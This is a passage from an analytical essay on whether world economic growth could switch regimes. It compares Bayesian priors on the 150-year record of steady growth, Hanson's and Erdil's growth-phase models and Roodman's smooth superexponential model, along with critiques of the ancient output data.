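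This bound is the highest hazard that remains barely plausible, not an estimate of the hazard. A hazard of zero fits the record best. The bound also falls slowly as years of steady growth accumulate. Lowering it to a 5% chance over 30 years would take about 1,750 such years.

Turning the record into a probability requires a prior, meaning a set of weights on the possible hazards before anyone looks at the data. For priors proportional to h^(a−1), the chance of a switch in the next t years is

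1 − (150 / (150 + t))^a

A uniform prior, which treats all hazards as equally likely, has a = 1 and gives 30/180, or 17%, for the next 30 years. The Jeffreys prior has a = ½ and gives 9%. Statisticians often choose it because the answer stays the same whether they describe the process by its yearly hazard or its average waiting time. The table adds other priors that a reasonable person might hold.

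| Prior on the yearly hazard | Chance of a switch in the next 30 years |
|---|---|
| Uniform | 17% |
| Jeffreys | 9% |
| Equal weight on each tenfold range, from 1 in 10,000 up to 1 | 5% |
| Equal weight on each tenfold range, from 1 in a million up to 1 | 2% |
| Exponential, with a mean of 1 in 1,000 | 2.5% |
| Even odds that the regime is permanent, otherwise uniform from 0 to 10% | 1% |

Every row uses the same data, but the answers differ by a factor of 16. The length of the record matters much less. Starting in 1900 instead of the 1870s raises the first two figures only to about 20% and 11%.

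The uniform prior is hard to defend as a real belief. It gives hazards between 50% and 51% a year as much weight as hazards between zero and 1%, although nobody thinks growth regimes usually last a year or two. The last row is also problematic because the record starts when it does only because growth had recently finished speeding up, so at least one earlier regime turned out not to be permanent. Most of the defensible answers probably lie between these two extremes, but the years of steady growth cannot narrow the range much further.

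The uniform prior is closely related to Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of success on the next trial at 1/(n + 2) after n failures in a row. When time is continuous, the result depends on how long a trial is. Treating the record as one 150-year trial gives a one-third chance of a switch in the next 150 years, while treating it as 150 one-year trials gives about half. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) corrects the formula so that the unit of time no longer matters. The corrected method requires adding one imaginary event when the record contains none, and again gives 17% for the next 30 years.

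### Electricity, engines and chips as failed trials

A count of years leaves out what happened during them. A sceptic can treat each of the four technologies Jones named, from electricity to the internet, as a trial in which a new regime could have begun but did not.

Four failures should lower a high starting estimate more than a low one. In the simplest version of the calculation, a forecaster who starts with a chance of 1 in k moves to 1 in (k + n) after n failures. Laplace's rule starts at 1 in 2, so four failures bring it down to 1 in 6, or 17%. A starting chance of 1 in 10 would fall to 7%, and a starting chance of 1 in 50 would fall only from 2% to 1.9%. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* argues that the rule usually overstates the chance of unprecedented events because it gives them even odds on the first trial, and recommends a lower starting figure based on comparable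 cases or common sense. But the failures also have less effect on a lower starting figure, so they most reduce the estimates of people who expected a great deal from every major technology.

The number of trials is also uncertain. A longer list of important inventions might contain 20, which would lower the estimate from Laplace's rule to below 5%. Some trials may also be unfinished. Rinehart (2024), in *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, points out that factories began to adopt electricity in the 1890s but did not finish switching from steam until the 1940s, and that automatic exchanges took nearly a century to replace hand-operated telephone switchboards. If the internet takes as long as electricity did, its full effect on growth may not be visible until the 2040s.

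The old technologies may have raised growth after all. Davidson notes that over the past 80 years the number of researchers has grown exponentially while growth in output per person has stayed constant, which suggests that useful ideas are getting harder to find. Without electricity and computers, growth might have fallen well below 2%, so the steady rate may hide the boost that each of them gave. This doesn't help the case for a jump very much, since AI might likewise only prevent a slowdown, keeping growth at 2% for another generation.

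The most important question is whether AI belongs in the same class as these inventions. Davidson argues that bottlenecks kept past automation from speeding up growth. Suppose machines make bread and cheese almost instantly, but a person still has to put the sandwich together. Sandwiches can then be made only as fast as that person works. Similarly, once farming became far more productive, people in rich countries had enough food, farming shrank to a small share of GDP, and further progress in it hardly affected total growth. AI that could do every job would leave no slow human step, so on this account its effect on growth would differ in kind from the tractor's.

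An exemption proposed only after the failures deserves suspicion, because someone could invent one for any favoured technology. This one has some independent support, since farming's shrinking share of output is well documented and the theory was not built to defend a forecast about AI. But it makes the forecast much narrower. If bottlenecks explain why electricity did not change the growth rate, AI that automates most work but leaves a few essential tasks to people could also leave it unchanged. The failed trials remain good evidence against expecting a new regime merely because AI is a general-purpose technology, but they have little bearing on what near-complete automation would do, because no earlier technology came close to it.

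### When the hazard is not constant

If a switch requires a particular technology, the calculations that assume a constant hazard don't apply, because the hazard would be practically zero until that technology existed and possibly high afterwards. Under this theory, 150 years of steady growth would be almost certain. They would be just as likely under a theory in which growth never changes, so the historical record can't help us choose between the two.

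Forecasters can then split the probability in two, as Davidson does. Davidson puts the chance that sufficiently capable AI arrives by 2100 at more than 30%, and the chance that it leads to explosive growth if it does at more than a third. Multiplying these gives a little over 10%. (An appendix gives about 30% as Davidson's overall figure.) The estimate depends almost entirely on forecasts of AI progress and on growth models, rather than on the ignorance story. Someone who rejects those forecasts and models can keep the ignorance story and still arrive at a much lower number.

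Even without a specific technology in mind, calendar years may be the wrong unit. Suppose the chance of a breakthrough depends on how much research is done, and research effort has grown by an illustrative 4% a year throughout the record. The past 150 years of research then equal only about 25 years at today's level, so the next 30 years will contain more research than the entire record even if effort stops growing. The chance of a switch in those 30 years is 55% with a uniform prior on the hazard per unit of research, and 33% with the Jeffreys prior. When the unit is a calendar year, the uniform prior gives 17%.

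These higher figures are probably overestimates. If ideas are getting harder to find, an hour of research today brings fewer chances of a breakthrough than an hour in 1900. Suppose instead that each doubling of output per person brings the same number of chances. Steady growth produces doublings at equal intervals, so this gives the same result as counting by calendar time. The choice of unit matters more here than the choice between the two best-known priors, and the growth record can't settle either choice.

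Rinehart is mostly sceptical about the size and speed of a switch. He expects artificial general intelligence to arrive within a lifetime, but doubts that firms will adopt it quickly, because they will need permits, new production methods and retraining. A switch that took 50 years, as electrification did, would still be a regime change, but not a sudden one. Rinehart also quotes the economist Matt Clancy's warning about models that predict 20% growth. Every model simplifies, and the further economists apply it from the conditions it was built for, the more likely it is that a harmless simplification becomes a serious error. The warning is fair, but it applies equally to a model that holds technological progress at its twentieth-century rate while machines take over research.

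### Unseen slumps and the end of 2% growth

The same statistical argument applies to stagnation and collapse. In 150 years the frontier has never seen a permanent end to growth or a collapse without recovery, so the annual probability of each has the same upper bound of 2%. *Peso Problems in the Estimation of the C-CAPM* uses this kind of unseen event to explain why asset prices fit standard models badly. If investors fear a disaster that does not occur in the sample, estimates of their attitude to risk will look implausible even when they are behaving sensibly. The record may even understate the risk of collapse, since nobody would be compiling growth statistics after one that ended civilisation.

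Because of this symmetry, the 17% figure depends on how switches are counted. If the uniform prior applies to a switch of any kind, the 17% is divided among booms, stagnation and collapse. If it applies separately to each of the three, each has a 17% chance, and the chance of at least one in 30 years rises to 42%. The data don't favor either way of counting. The argument therefore answers the objection that steady growth makes a boom practically impossible, but it provides no evidence that a boom is coming. That evidence has to come from a theory of what drives growth or from older history.

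On theory alone, slower growth is at least as plausible. In many models where economic activity produces new technology, growth stays constant only if one parameter has exactly the right value. If the value is slightly higher, growth rises without limit, and if it is slightly lower, growth fades towards zero. Peretto (2020) built a model without this problem, in which new firms absorb the extra research, but Davidson objects that it implies the number of firms should grow faster than the population. Davidson concludes that the steady growth of the twentieth century may well be a transition, and gives only about a 20% chance that some mechanism will keep growth exponential until 2100. In the models Davidson trusts most, steady growth comes from a rising number of researchers. Since the United Nations expects population growth to slow, those models imply that growth in output per person will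 slow too, unless AI does the research.

Physical limits mean that 2% annual growth must eventually end. Holden Karnofsky calculates in *This Can't Go On* that after 8,200 years of such growth, the economy would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. The galaxy contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, so every atom would have to support several economies the size of today's. He also cites a similar calculation that energy use growing 2.3% a year would match the output of all the stars in the galaxy within 2,500 years.

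Some readers objected that economic value need not use up material, since people can come to value the same atoms more highly. Karnofsky replied in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"* with a deliberately extreme example, in which every atom in the galaxy is a person and each second of that person's year is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year. At 2% annual growth, the economy would reach that total in about 9,150 years, and 1,200 years later it would have to be some 20 billion times larger still. The example makes 10,000 more years of 2% growth very hard to believe, though Karnofsky does not present it as a mathematical proof.

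The physical limit is too distant to show when the change would come. If the chance of a switch is the same every year, it must be at least 0.037% a year for 2% growth to have a 95% probability of ending within 8,200 years. That implies a chance of about 1% in the next 30 years. Together, the limit and the 150 years of steady growth therefore leave a range of about 1% to 45% for the chance of a switch in that period. Even the lower figure assumes that 2% growth ends in a switch, but it could instead decline gradually over centuries, with no single date marking the change.

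It is just as unclear whether growth will speed up or slow down. Karnofsky lists stagnation, explosion and collapse as possible futures, and considers further acceleration more likely than a gradual slowdown because growth has sped up over the long run. The physical limits set by atoms and stars don't support that view. They restrict fast growth much more than slow growth, since an economy that doubled every year would reach them within about 250 years.

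## World history read as a sequence of growth phases

The past 150 years contain no switch to much faster growth, but longer histories may contain two. Output grew imperceptibly while people lived by hunting and gathering, faster once they farmed, and much faster after they industrialised. If these were regime changes, forecasters can study the dates and sizes of actual switches. Hanson (1998) made the best-known attempt to do this in a working paper, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*. Its May 2000 revision fits the whole of human history with three growth rates.

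### Three exponentials for two million years

Hanson's series has 54 estimates of world output, from two million BC to 2000. Most come from the economic historian Brad De Long, who inferred ancient output from ancient population by assuming a simple link between population growth and income per person. The unit is the number of people a year's output could support at subsistence, and the series starts at about 10,000. Only two estimates cover the time before 10,000 BC, so the early part of the series is very uncertain.

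A growth mode, in Hanson's terms, is a process that makes output grow at one constant exponential rate. The simplest way to combine several modes is to add them:

Y(t) = A₁e^(r₁t) + A₂e^(r₂t) + A₃e^(r₃t) + A₄e^(r₄t)

In this sum of exponentials, the slowest-growing term is the largest at first and sets the growth rate of the total. A faster term that starts out tiny eventually overtakes it, and total growth speeds up to match. Four terms fit the series with an average error of 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, a curve of continuous acceleration that reached infinity in 2004. But one of the four terms, which doubled every 58 years and was the largest from 1730 to 1903, matched no recognisable kind of economy. It seemed to be there only to soften the change from farming to industry, which a sum of exponentials makes too abrupt.

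Hanson therefore tried a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) combination, a formula economists use for inputs that can partly replace one another. For an old mode x and a new mode y, it is

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a = 1, this is ordinary addition. When a is larger, the modes compete, for example for the same land and workers, and the switch is sharp. When a is below 1, the modes complement each other and the switch is gradual. At any moment, the total growth rate is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, and the new mode's weight is y^a / (x^a + y^a). If a is small, that weight rises slowly even when y grows much faster than x.

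With this formula, three modes fit the series with an average error of 1.7%.

| Mode | Doubling time | Became the largest mode | Doublings of world output | Exponent a for the switch into it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 8.9 | not estimated |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 9.2 | 0.094 |

The close fit is weaker evidence for phases than it looks. Both of Hanson's models have eight adjustable parameters, compared with three for a basic hyperbola. In the discussion of Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that the extra parameters should improve the fit in any case, and that three exponentials describe the centuries since 1500 badly. David Roodman, who has modelled the same history as one continuous acceleration, added that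 Hanson never systematically tests how well his models fit. Without a statistical model of the errors, nobody can tell how surprising the gap between 1.7% and 10% should be.

Roodman also points out in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) that Hanson's equations, taken literally, imply that every later growth mode was already under way among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago. In the four-term version, the farming economy of that time could have supported about 10^−690 of a person.

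Hanson suggests a more sensible reading, in which a new mode becomes possible only when the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. Chu and Xu (2024) built such a model in *From Neolithic Revolution to industrialization*. Farming begins when the population passes one threshold and industry when it passes another, but the population can also stop growing before it reaches either. Thresholds explain how growth could come in phases, but we can't infer from them whether another lies ahead.

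### The slow arrival of industry

The exponents determine how long each transition lasted. If a transition runs from the time the new mode has 10% of the weight to the time it has 90%, its length in years is

4.4 / (a × (r₂ − r₁))

where r₁ and r₂ are the old and new growth rates in log terms. By this measure the switch to farming took about 2,400 years. The switch to industry takes about 430, from the early 1800s to the 2230s, so it is only half complete today. With farming's exponent, it would have taken about 17 years.

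This history weakens the case for a jump. Both transitions took much longer than a decade, and the transition to industry, which has by far the better records, was the more gradual of the two relative to the growth rates involved. The evidence for a sharp switch to farming consists of a few rough population estimates.

Ege Erdil, who has built a phase model, attributes part of the slowness to geography. Industrialization began in Britain and the Netherlands, spread to the rest of Europe and later reached Japan, so a world total blends many national transitions into one long one. But Britain's own transition was also gradual. One of Erdil's critics cited estimates that British output grew by 0.6% a year from 1476 to 1781, already fast for a farming society, and by 2% a year from then until the early 1900s. Erdil conceded that these figures support a smoother model and that the picture was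 less clear than he had thought.

In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson later described the switch to farming as gradual too. He expects that growth accelerated smoothly from about 100,000 years ago until farming reached nearly full speed about 5,000 years ago. He thinks finds of advanced tools and settlements that are older than archaeologists expected support this view. A gradual switch is hard to reconcile with his fitted exponent of 2.4. If he is right, there is no historical example of a sharp transition.

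The length of the next switch also depends on the new growth rate, so the switch could be fast even with a low exponent. A switch from 2% to 20% growth would take about 290 years with industry's exponent and 11 years with farming's. A switch to an economy that doubled every few weeks would take about three years, even with industry's exponent. For more moderate accelerations, the speed depends mostly on whether the new economy replaces the old one or has to work alongside it.

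### From past ratios to a doubling time of weeks

To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumes that two numbers describe each transition, each drawn from its own fixed distribution. One is how many times output doubles before the next mode takes over, and the other is how much faster the next mode grows. For an extra data point, he adds a mode from before human history, the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years.

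In the CES model, hunting grew about 160 times faster than brain size, farming about 240 times faster than hunting, and industry about 150 times faster than farming. Industry's doubling time is 6.3 years. If the next mode sped up by one of these ratios, its doubling time would be 2.1, 1.3 or 2.3 weeks, respectively. In Hanson's illustration, the new mode first becomes noticeable in 2041, when it raises the growth rate by 6%, for example from 3% to 3.2%. By 2047, output has multiplied by more than it did between two million BC and 2040.

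The projected dates for the next mode are much less consistent. If industry had lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996, both before Hanson wrote. If industry lasted sixteen doublings, as the growth of brain size did, the date would be 2072. Counting only how many times each mode's own term doubled while it was the largest term gives 2067, 2075 or 2120.

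Three ratios, however similar, are too few to predict the next doubling time precisely. If the logarithms of the ratios come from a normal distribution, a standard 95% prediction interval for the next doubling time runs from three and a half days to seven weeks. Brain size is not a measure of economic output, and dropping it leaves only two ratios. The interval then runs from 85 minutes to seven years, which includes the possibility of no acceleration.

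The starting point is uncertain as well, because the CES model has growth settling at a doubling time of 6.3 years after the transition, and the world economy has never doubled that fast. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson puts the doubling time over the past century at about 15 years, or sixty times faster than under farming. Another sixtyfold acceleration would give a doubling time of three months. The sum of four exponentials gives a doubling time anywhere from under three weeks to four years. Hanson's forecasts have varied too. In June 1998, in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he expected a doubling time of between one month and four years, while a later abstract of the paper puts it in days.

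Hanson also checked what the models would have predicted from data up to 1900. The four-term sum forecast a 35-fold rise in world output over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold rise. The CES model, which Hanson prefers, forecast only a 22-fold rise, mainly because it placed the midpoint of the industrial transition in 2060 instead of 2020. That forecast implies annual growth of 3.1%, compared with the actual 3.7%, a fairly small error for a forecast covering a century. But industrialisation was well under way by 1900, so the test shows how well the models extrapolate a transition that has already started, not whether they can predict a new growth mode before it begins.

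Both models have matched the data less well since Hanson wrote. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, according to Roodman, but the four-term sum implies a rise of about 2.4-fold and the CES model a rise of about 2.7-fold. The CES model implies such a large rise because its growth rate should still be climbing towards 11.6% a year.

Karnofsky thinks explosive growth this century is plausible, but in *A note on historical economic growth* he sees no very strong reason why growth modes should follow any pattern in their timing or speed. If they do, he considers Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess.

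### Erdil's waiting times

*Phase Transitions and AGI* (Erdil, 2022), an essay for a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, uses a much simpler model because it predicts only when the industrial phase will end. The model measures time in doublings of world output instead of years. The phases differ enormously in years but are similar in doublings. Erdil takes the first two counts from Hanson's work, about 8.9 doublings under hunting and 7.5 under farming, and estimates that output has doubled about 10 times in the 200 years of the industrial phase.

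Suppose that the hazard of a phase ending is a constant λ per doubling. The number of doublings in a phase, D, then follows an exponential distribution:

P(D > x) = e^(−λx)

Erdil starts with a prior for λ proportional to 1/λ, the Jeffreys prior for data on waiting times. (The Jeffreys prior used above for the 150-year record is slightly different, because it applies to counts of events.) The two completed phases add up to 16.4 doublings, which turns the prior into a gamma distribution with shape 2 and rate 16.4. Ten more doublings without a switch raise the rate to 26.4. The chance that the industrial phase ends within the next x doublings is then

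1 − (26.4 / (26.4 + x))²

For two doublings, or about 40 years at the current pace, this gives 14%, the figure Erdil obtained by simulation. The chance reaches 50% after about 11 doublings, or 220 years. (Erdil also mentions a median of seven doublings, which comes from fixing the hazard at 10% per doubling.)

With two events in the record, the estimate depends less on the prior than it does for the modern record, which has none. Replacing Erdil's prior with a uniform one raises the chance of another event in the next two doublings from 14% to 20%, whereas the choice of prior could change the answer for the modern record 16-fold. The hazard λ is still very uncertain, with a 95% range of about 1% to 21% per doubling even if the exponential model is correct.

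The exponential model may not be correct, and other waiting-time distributions give very different dates. Erdil also tried a Pareto distribution, whose heavy tail allows some phases to last an enormous number of doublings. Phases could instead be more regular than the exponential model assumes. Erdil loosely describes their length as ten doublings, give or take a factor of two, which would correspond to a lognormal distribution with a median of 10 and a standard deviation of a factor of two.

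| Distribution of phase length | Ends within 1 doubling (20 years) | Within 2 (40 years) | Within 5 (100 years) | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto | 2.5% | 5% | 10% | 175 doublings |
| Exponential | 7% | 14% | 29% | 11 doublings |
| Lognormal | 11% | 21% | 44% | 6 doublings |

Erdil prefers the exponential version because the Pareto one gives too much weight to physically impossible futures. This is a strong objection, since the Pareto model implies a 47% chance that the industrial phase lasts for another 234 doublings, enough to reach the physical limit in Karnofsky's calculation. But the limit rules out only extremely long phases, so it doesn't help us choose between the exponential and lognormal versions. Two completed phases are too few to decide between them either.

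The essay mainly argued against forecasts that transformative AI, which Erdil defines as AI that triggers a phase transition, would arrive soon. To raise the chance of a transition within two doublings from 14% to 50%, a forecaster needs evidence that is about six times more likely if the transition is that close than if it is not. Erdil thought the evidence fell far short of this. He was writing in early 2022, before ChatGPT. Someone who considers later progress in AI to be evidence at least that strong could accept his calculation and still expect a transition within 40 years.

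If there is a transition in the next hundred years or so, Erdil gives a 65% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will be the cause. Multiplying this by the 29% chance of a transition within five doublings gives about a 19% chance of an AI-driven transition within a century. He doesn't go above 65% because the cause may be something nobody has noticed yet. He argues that industry, for example, was not growing especially fast in 1400. Hanson is a little more hopeful about early signs, since a new growth mode should start as a small part of the old economy, already growing at the new rate. He gives the example of scientific journals, whose number has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double.

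Erdil expects output itself to give little warning of a new growth phase. In his estimate, the two past transitions lasted about 1,000 and 200 years, much less than the previous phase's doubling time. With output now doubling every 20 years or so, signs might appear less than a decade ahead, so he does not count today's ordinary growth as evidence against a transition later this century. Much of this depends on how one dates the start of a transition, and the fitted CES curve gives lengths about twice as long as Erdil's.

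### Do the two transitions belong together?

Both forecasts treat farming and industry as the same kind of event. One reader of Erdil's essay suspected that three loosely related periods looked like the product of a single law largely because the essay called them "phases". Newberry (2023), in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, finds that population data broadly show two shifts, with typical growth rising from about zero to 0.1% a year and then to 1%. But he warns that these shifts do not necessarily mean anything special happened at the turning points.

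The two transitions also had different results. The economic historian George Grantham describes history as three steady states separated by two phase transitions, but notes that only industry led to lasting growth in income per person. Over nine millennia, the gains from farming went into a larger population and left people hardly richer, and possibly poorer. Total output has therefore gone through two transitions, but output per person has gone through only one, and a single completed phase is not enough to estimate how much phases vary in length.

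Erdil conceded that his essay alone did not justify the word "phase", but said he was relying on other historical evidence. Industrialisation brought falling birth rates, urbanisation and new forms of government along with faster growth, and he thinks so many changes at once point to a real break. He also denied proposing a common cause, since his calculation uses only the number of doublings in each phase. Phase transitions in physics need not be alike either. As aluminium vapour cools, it condenses, freezes and finally becomes a superconductor, and the last change affects its conductivity rather than its density.

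The analogy shows that "phase" need not imply a single mechanism, but it also gives critics a stronger objection. Averaging the temperatures at which aluminium condenses and freezes would not predict the temperature at which it becomes a superconductor. Erdil's calculation assumes that the length of one phase helps predict the length of the next, and the existence of past transitions is not enough to justify that assumption.

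His other reply was that every forecast needs some model. Standard macroeconomic models also impose a law on history by assuming that technology improves at a fixed average rate, and several thousand years of data contradict that assumption. He would rather use a rough model that allows for switches between growth phases than one that excludes them. That is a good reason to give a new phase some probability, but it doesn't establish whether 14% in 40 years is closer to the truth than 5% or 21%.

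## World history read as one continuous acceleration

The main alternative to a history of phases is that a single law of growth has held since before farming. A bigger economy has more people to think of new methods and more output to spend on developing them, so growth speeds up as the economy expands. On this view, farming and industry were unusually steep stretches of one long curve. If the same process continued, it would produce explosive growth without a new regime.

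### Why the curve reaches infinity

Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) illustrates the mechanism with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it adds one unit to each input. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, because it is like building a second copy of the economy. Doubling technology doubles output again, to 4. The economy now has four times as much to invest, so in the next generation every input rises from 2 to 6 and output rises ninefold, to 36. If technology had stayed at 1, output would only have doubled each generation. Technology makes the difference because, unlike a plough, the same idea can be used by everyone at once.

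The simplest equation for this kind of growth is

growth rate = s × y^B

where y is output and s is a constant. The exponent B measures how strongly growth depends on size. If B is 0, growth is exponential. If B is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever output doubles. For any B above zero, growth is superexponential and output reaches infinity at a definite date.

To see why, write the equation as dy/dt = s × y^(1+B), divide both sides by y^(1+B) and integrate:

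y(t)^(−B) = y(0)^(−B) − sBt

The right-hand side falls by the same amount every year, so it eventually reaches zero, and y^(−B) can only be zero if y is infinite. Output therefore becomes infinite after 1/(B × g) years, where g is the growth rate at the start. With B at 0.55 and growth starting at 3%, this takes about 61 years. The first doubling takes just under 20 years, the next about 13 and the one after about 9. Each doubling takes 68% as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into those 61 years.

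Under the same formula, with B at 0.55, the growth rate takes about 42 years to rise from 3% to 10%, then only 12 more to reach 30%. A smooth process can therefore end in something close to a sudden switch.

Standard growth theory avoids predicting infinite output by assuming that technology and population grow at fixed rates set outside the model. Roodman shows that if every input depends on output instead, steady growth almost never occurs, even if ideas become much harder to find. In his illustrative model, growth still tends to explode unless each doubling of technology cuts the gain from a dollar of research by a factor of about 500. US data since 1930 suggest a factor of about eight. But the model also assumes that more output leads to more people, and the best-known failed forecast of this kind relied on the same assumption.

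### The doomsday of 13 November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted this curve to 2,000 years of world population in a paper in *Science*. Their fitted curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, and the choice of a Friday the 13th suggests that they were partly joking. That date has now passed, and the world population is a little over eight billion.

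The forecast looked good for a while. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, eight years after the forecast was published. With B at about 1, the value that fits the population data, that growth rate implies that population would become infinite 48 years later, in 2016, which is earlier than forecast. The growth rate fell by half over the next five decades, as the average number of births per woman dropped from about 5 in the early 1950s to 2.5 in the late 2010s.

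The law's close fit to 2,000 years of data did not show that it would later fail, because richer societies in those years had usually turned their extra output into more people. Once they stopped, the law no longer applied. This was a regime change toward slower growth.

Later researchers have mostly switched from population to output, which is a better measure of the capacity to innovate. Output growth has slowed less than population growth, partly because poor countries have been catching up. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth rates in De Long's series, which Hanson used, rise roughly in line with the size of the world economy.

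### A diffusion fitted to 12,000 years

Roodman wrote the most careful version of the smooth view in 2020 and posted it as a preprint in May 2026. Earlier researchers had mostly drawn a curve through the data and treated the gaps as errors. But a shock changes everything that follows. If someone invents the wheel a thousand years early, the economy becomes larger, which makes it grow faster from then on. Roodman builds this into the equation:

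dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY) dt + σ√(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW

The first term is the superexponential growth described above. The second allows for decay at a constant rate, with δ below zero, as when people forget techniques. The last is random noise from the same Brownian motion as in an ordinary diffusion, scaled by σ. The equation has no jump term and no second regime, so it directly tests whether either is needed to explain history.

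Roodman fits it to 35 estimates of gross world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019, using one estimate per decade after 1950. B comes out at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. This firmly rejects a constant growth rate, but hardly anyone believes growth has been constant for 12,000 years. In this fit, Roodman does not compare the smooth curve with a series of phases.

Projected from its 2019 level, output becomes infinite in a median year of 2047, with a standard error of eight years. The projected chance that it never does is about 1 in 10^69. Starting the data a million years ago, or using yearly figures after 1950, moves the median to between 2041 and 2073. On the path to 2047, output reaches $500 trillion in 2037, which would require average growth of about 11% a year from 2019.

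The curve was already too steep when the data ended. Roodman's estimates of s and B imply growth of about 7% in 2019, but world output grew by 2.9%. Starting from 2.9% with the same B would delay infinite output until about 2082. The 2047 date therefore depends on growth quickly catching up with the curve.

Chance also matters a great deal in this model. Of 20 simulated histories that begin in 10,000 BCE, one explodes by 3000 BCE and others still have not by 5000 CE. If the model is right, the date of industrialisation was largely luck and needs no special explanation.

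Roodman does not expect infinite output. He cites the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who argue that an infinity in a model foreshadows a "change of regime", because a factor the model could once safely ignore starts to matter. In one of his simulations, this factor is natural resources, which rapid growth uses up, and output collapses to zero. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than the past two centuries suggest, and that it could spike or plunge. Even if growth has accelerated smoothly so far, it may therefore end in a break, but this view doesn't predict which kind.

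### Where the smooth curve misses

Roodman's tests of his own model are the most useful part of his work for studying jumps. Given one observation, the fitted equation produces a probability distribution for the next, and the actual figure falls at some percentile of that distribution. If only 5% of simulated paths end higher than actual output, for example, output is at the 95th percentile.

If the model is correct, these percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100, since 10% of outcomes should fall below the 10th percentile, 20% below the 20th, and so on. They should also be independent, because each forecast starts from the latest level of output, which already reflects past shocks, so only new shocks can move the next percentile up or down. A run of high percentiles means something lasting is missing from the model.

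The percentiles pass the test for an even spread (p = 0.49), although Roodman warns that 35 observations may be too few to reveal a problem. They fail the test for independence (p = 0.007), and with yearly data after 1950 they fail both tests.

In a stricter test, he fits the model only to the data before each date and then forecasts the next observation. World output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the forecast based on data up to 1700. The 1870 and 1913 figures were both above the 90th percentile of their forecasts, even though the model had by then been fitted to data that included 1820. If the model were right, the chance of three such results in a row anywhere among the 14 forecasts would be only about 1%. That figure slightly overstates the evidence against the model, because he did not choose this pattern in advance.

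Later observations were low, though the paper describes all those since 1960 this way and the essay only the four since 1990. The difference matters little, because in the fit to all the data each observation from 1960 onwards falls at a lower percentile than the one before. Roodman's parameters and output estimates show the pattern in growth rates. The table's forecasts are approximate medians, each starting from actual output at the beginning of the period.

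| Period | Actual growth of world output, % a year | Median forecast, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1700–1820 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 1820–1870 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 1950–1960 | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| 1960–1970 | 5.0 | 2.1 |
| 1970–1980 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| 1980–1990 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| 1990–2000 | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| 2000–2010 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| 2010–2019 | 3.6 | 6.6 |

A switch between two growth regimes would produce this pattern. During the switch, growth exceeds a curve that must also fit the earlier centuries of slow growth. Once the switch is complete, growth levels off, but the curve keeps rising because the economy keeps getting larger. Actual growth climbed to 5% and then settled between 3% and 4%, while the forecasts kept rising to 6.6%.

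At today's level of output, the model's random shocks have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points a year, so no single recent growth figure is very surprising. Growth of 3.6% from 2010 to 2019, for example, falls a little above the 20th percentile. But shocks that large are another sign that the model fits poorly, because yearly growth in Roodman's series has stayed between −0.7% and 7.3% since 1950.

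The tests reject this particular smooth model, but they don't confirm a regime change. A smooth model in which good and bad spells last for decades could produce the same runs, and wars, postwar rebuilding and catch-up growth in Asia all lasted that long. Roodman also tied the size of the shocks to B so that he could solve the equation exactly, and he admits that he may have misjudged how random history was as a result. Slower population growth partly explains the recent shortfall. It has fallen by about one percentage point since 1968, which is a third of the gap between forecast and actual growth in the 2010s.

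The data in the table fit a slow change of regime at least as well as a sudden jump. Growth took about 250 years to rise from 0.5% to 5%, and the series has no estimates between 1700 and 1820.

The smooth model fits output per person much worse. Roodman fitted it to income in France, using France to represent the frontier because its records are unusually long. The median simulated path, starting in 10,000 BCE, explodes by 6600 BCE. Real incomes stayed almost flat for thousands of years and then rose within a few centuries, and a one-variable equation does not easily reproduce both. This is stronger evidence against a single law for the frontier growth rate, which has stayed near 2%, than against one for total world output.

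### How much of ancient output is guesswork

All of this relies on ancient figures, and the researcher Ben Garfinkel argues in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that most of them are meaningless. He examined the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in a book written decades earlier.

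Roodman relies on many of the same estimates, from an atlas of population history by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote of their methods, "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." To get output, Roodman multiplies population by income per person, which he sets at a subsistence level of $400 a year in 10,000 BCE. He assumes that income rose and fell with population between the few dates before 1500 for which the historian Angus Maddison estimated income. As a result, average income in Roodman's series falls slightly between 1300 and 1400, even though historians think the Black Death made surviving Europeans richer.

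De Long's series has a different weakness. The link he assumed between population growth and income comes from the period between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War. Maddison's later estimates for the first millennium CE show income falling slightly, whereas De Long's method had it rising by about a fifth. Any smooth law found in such data may partly reflect the assumptions used to construct them.

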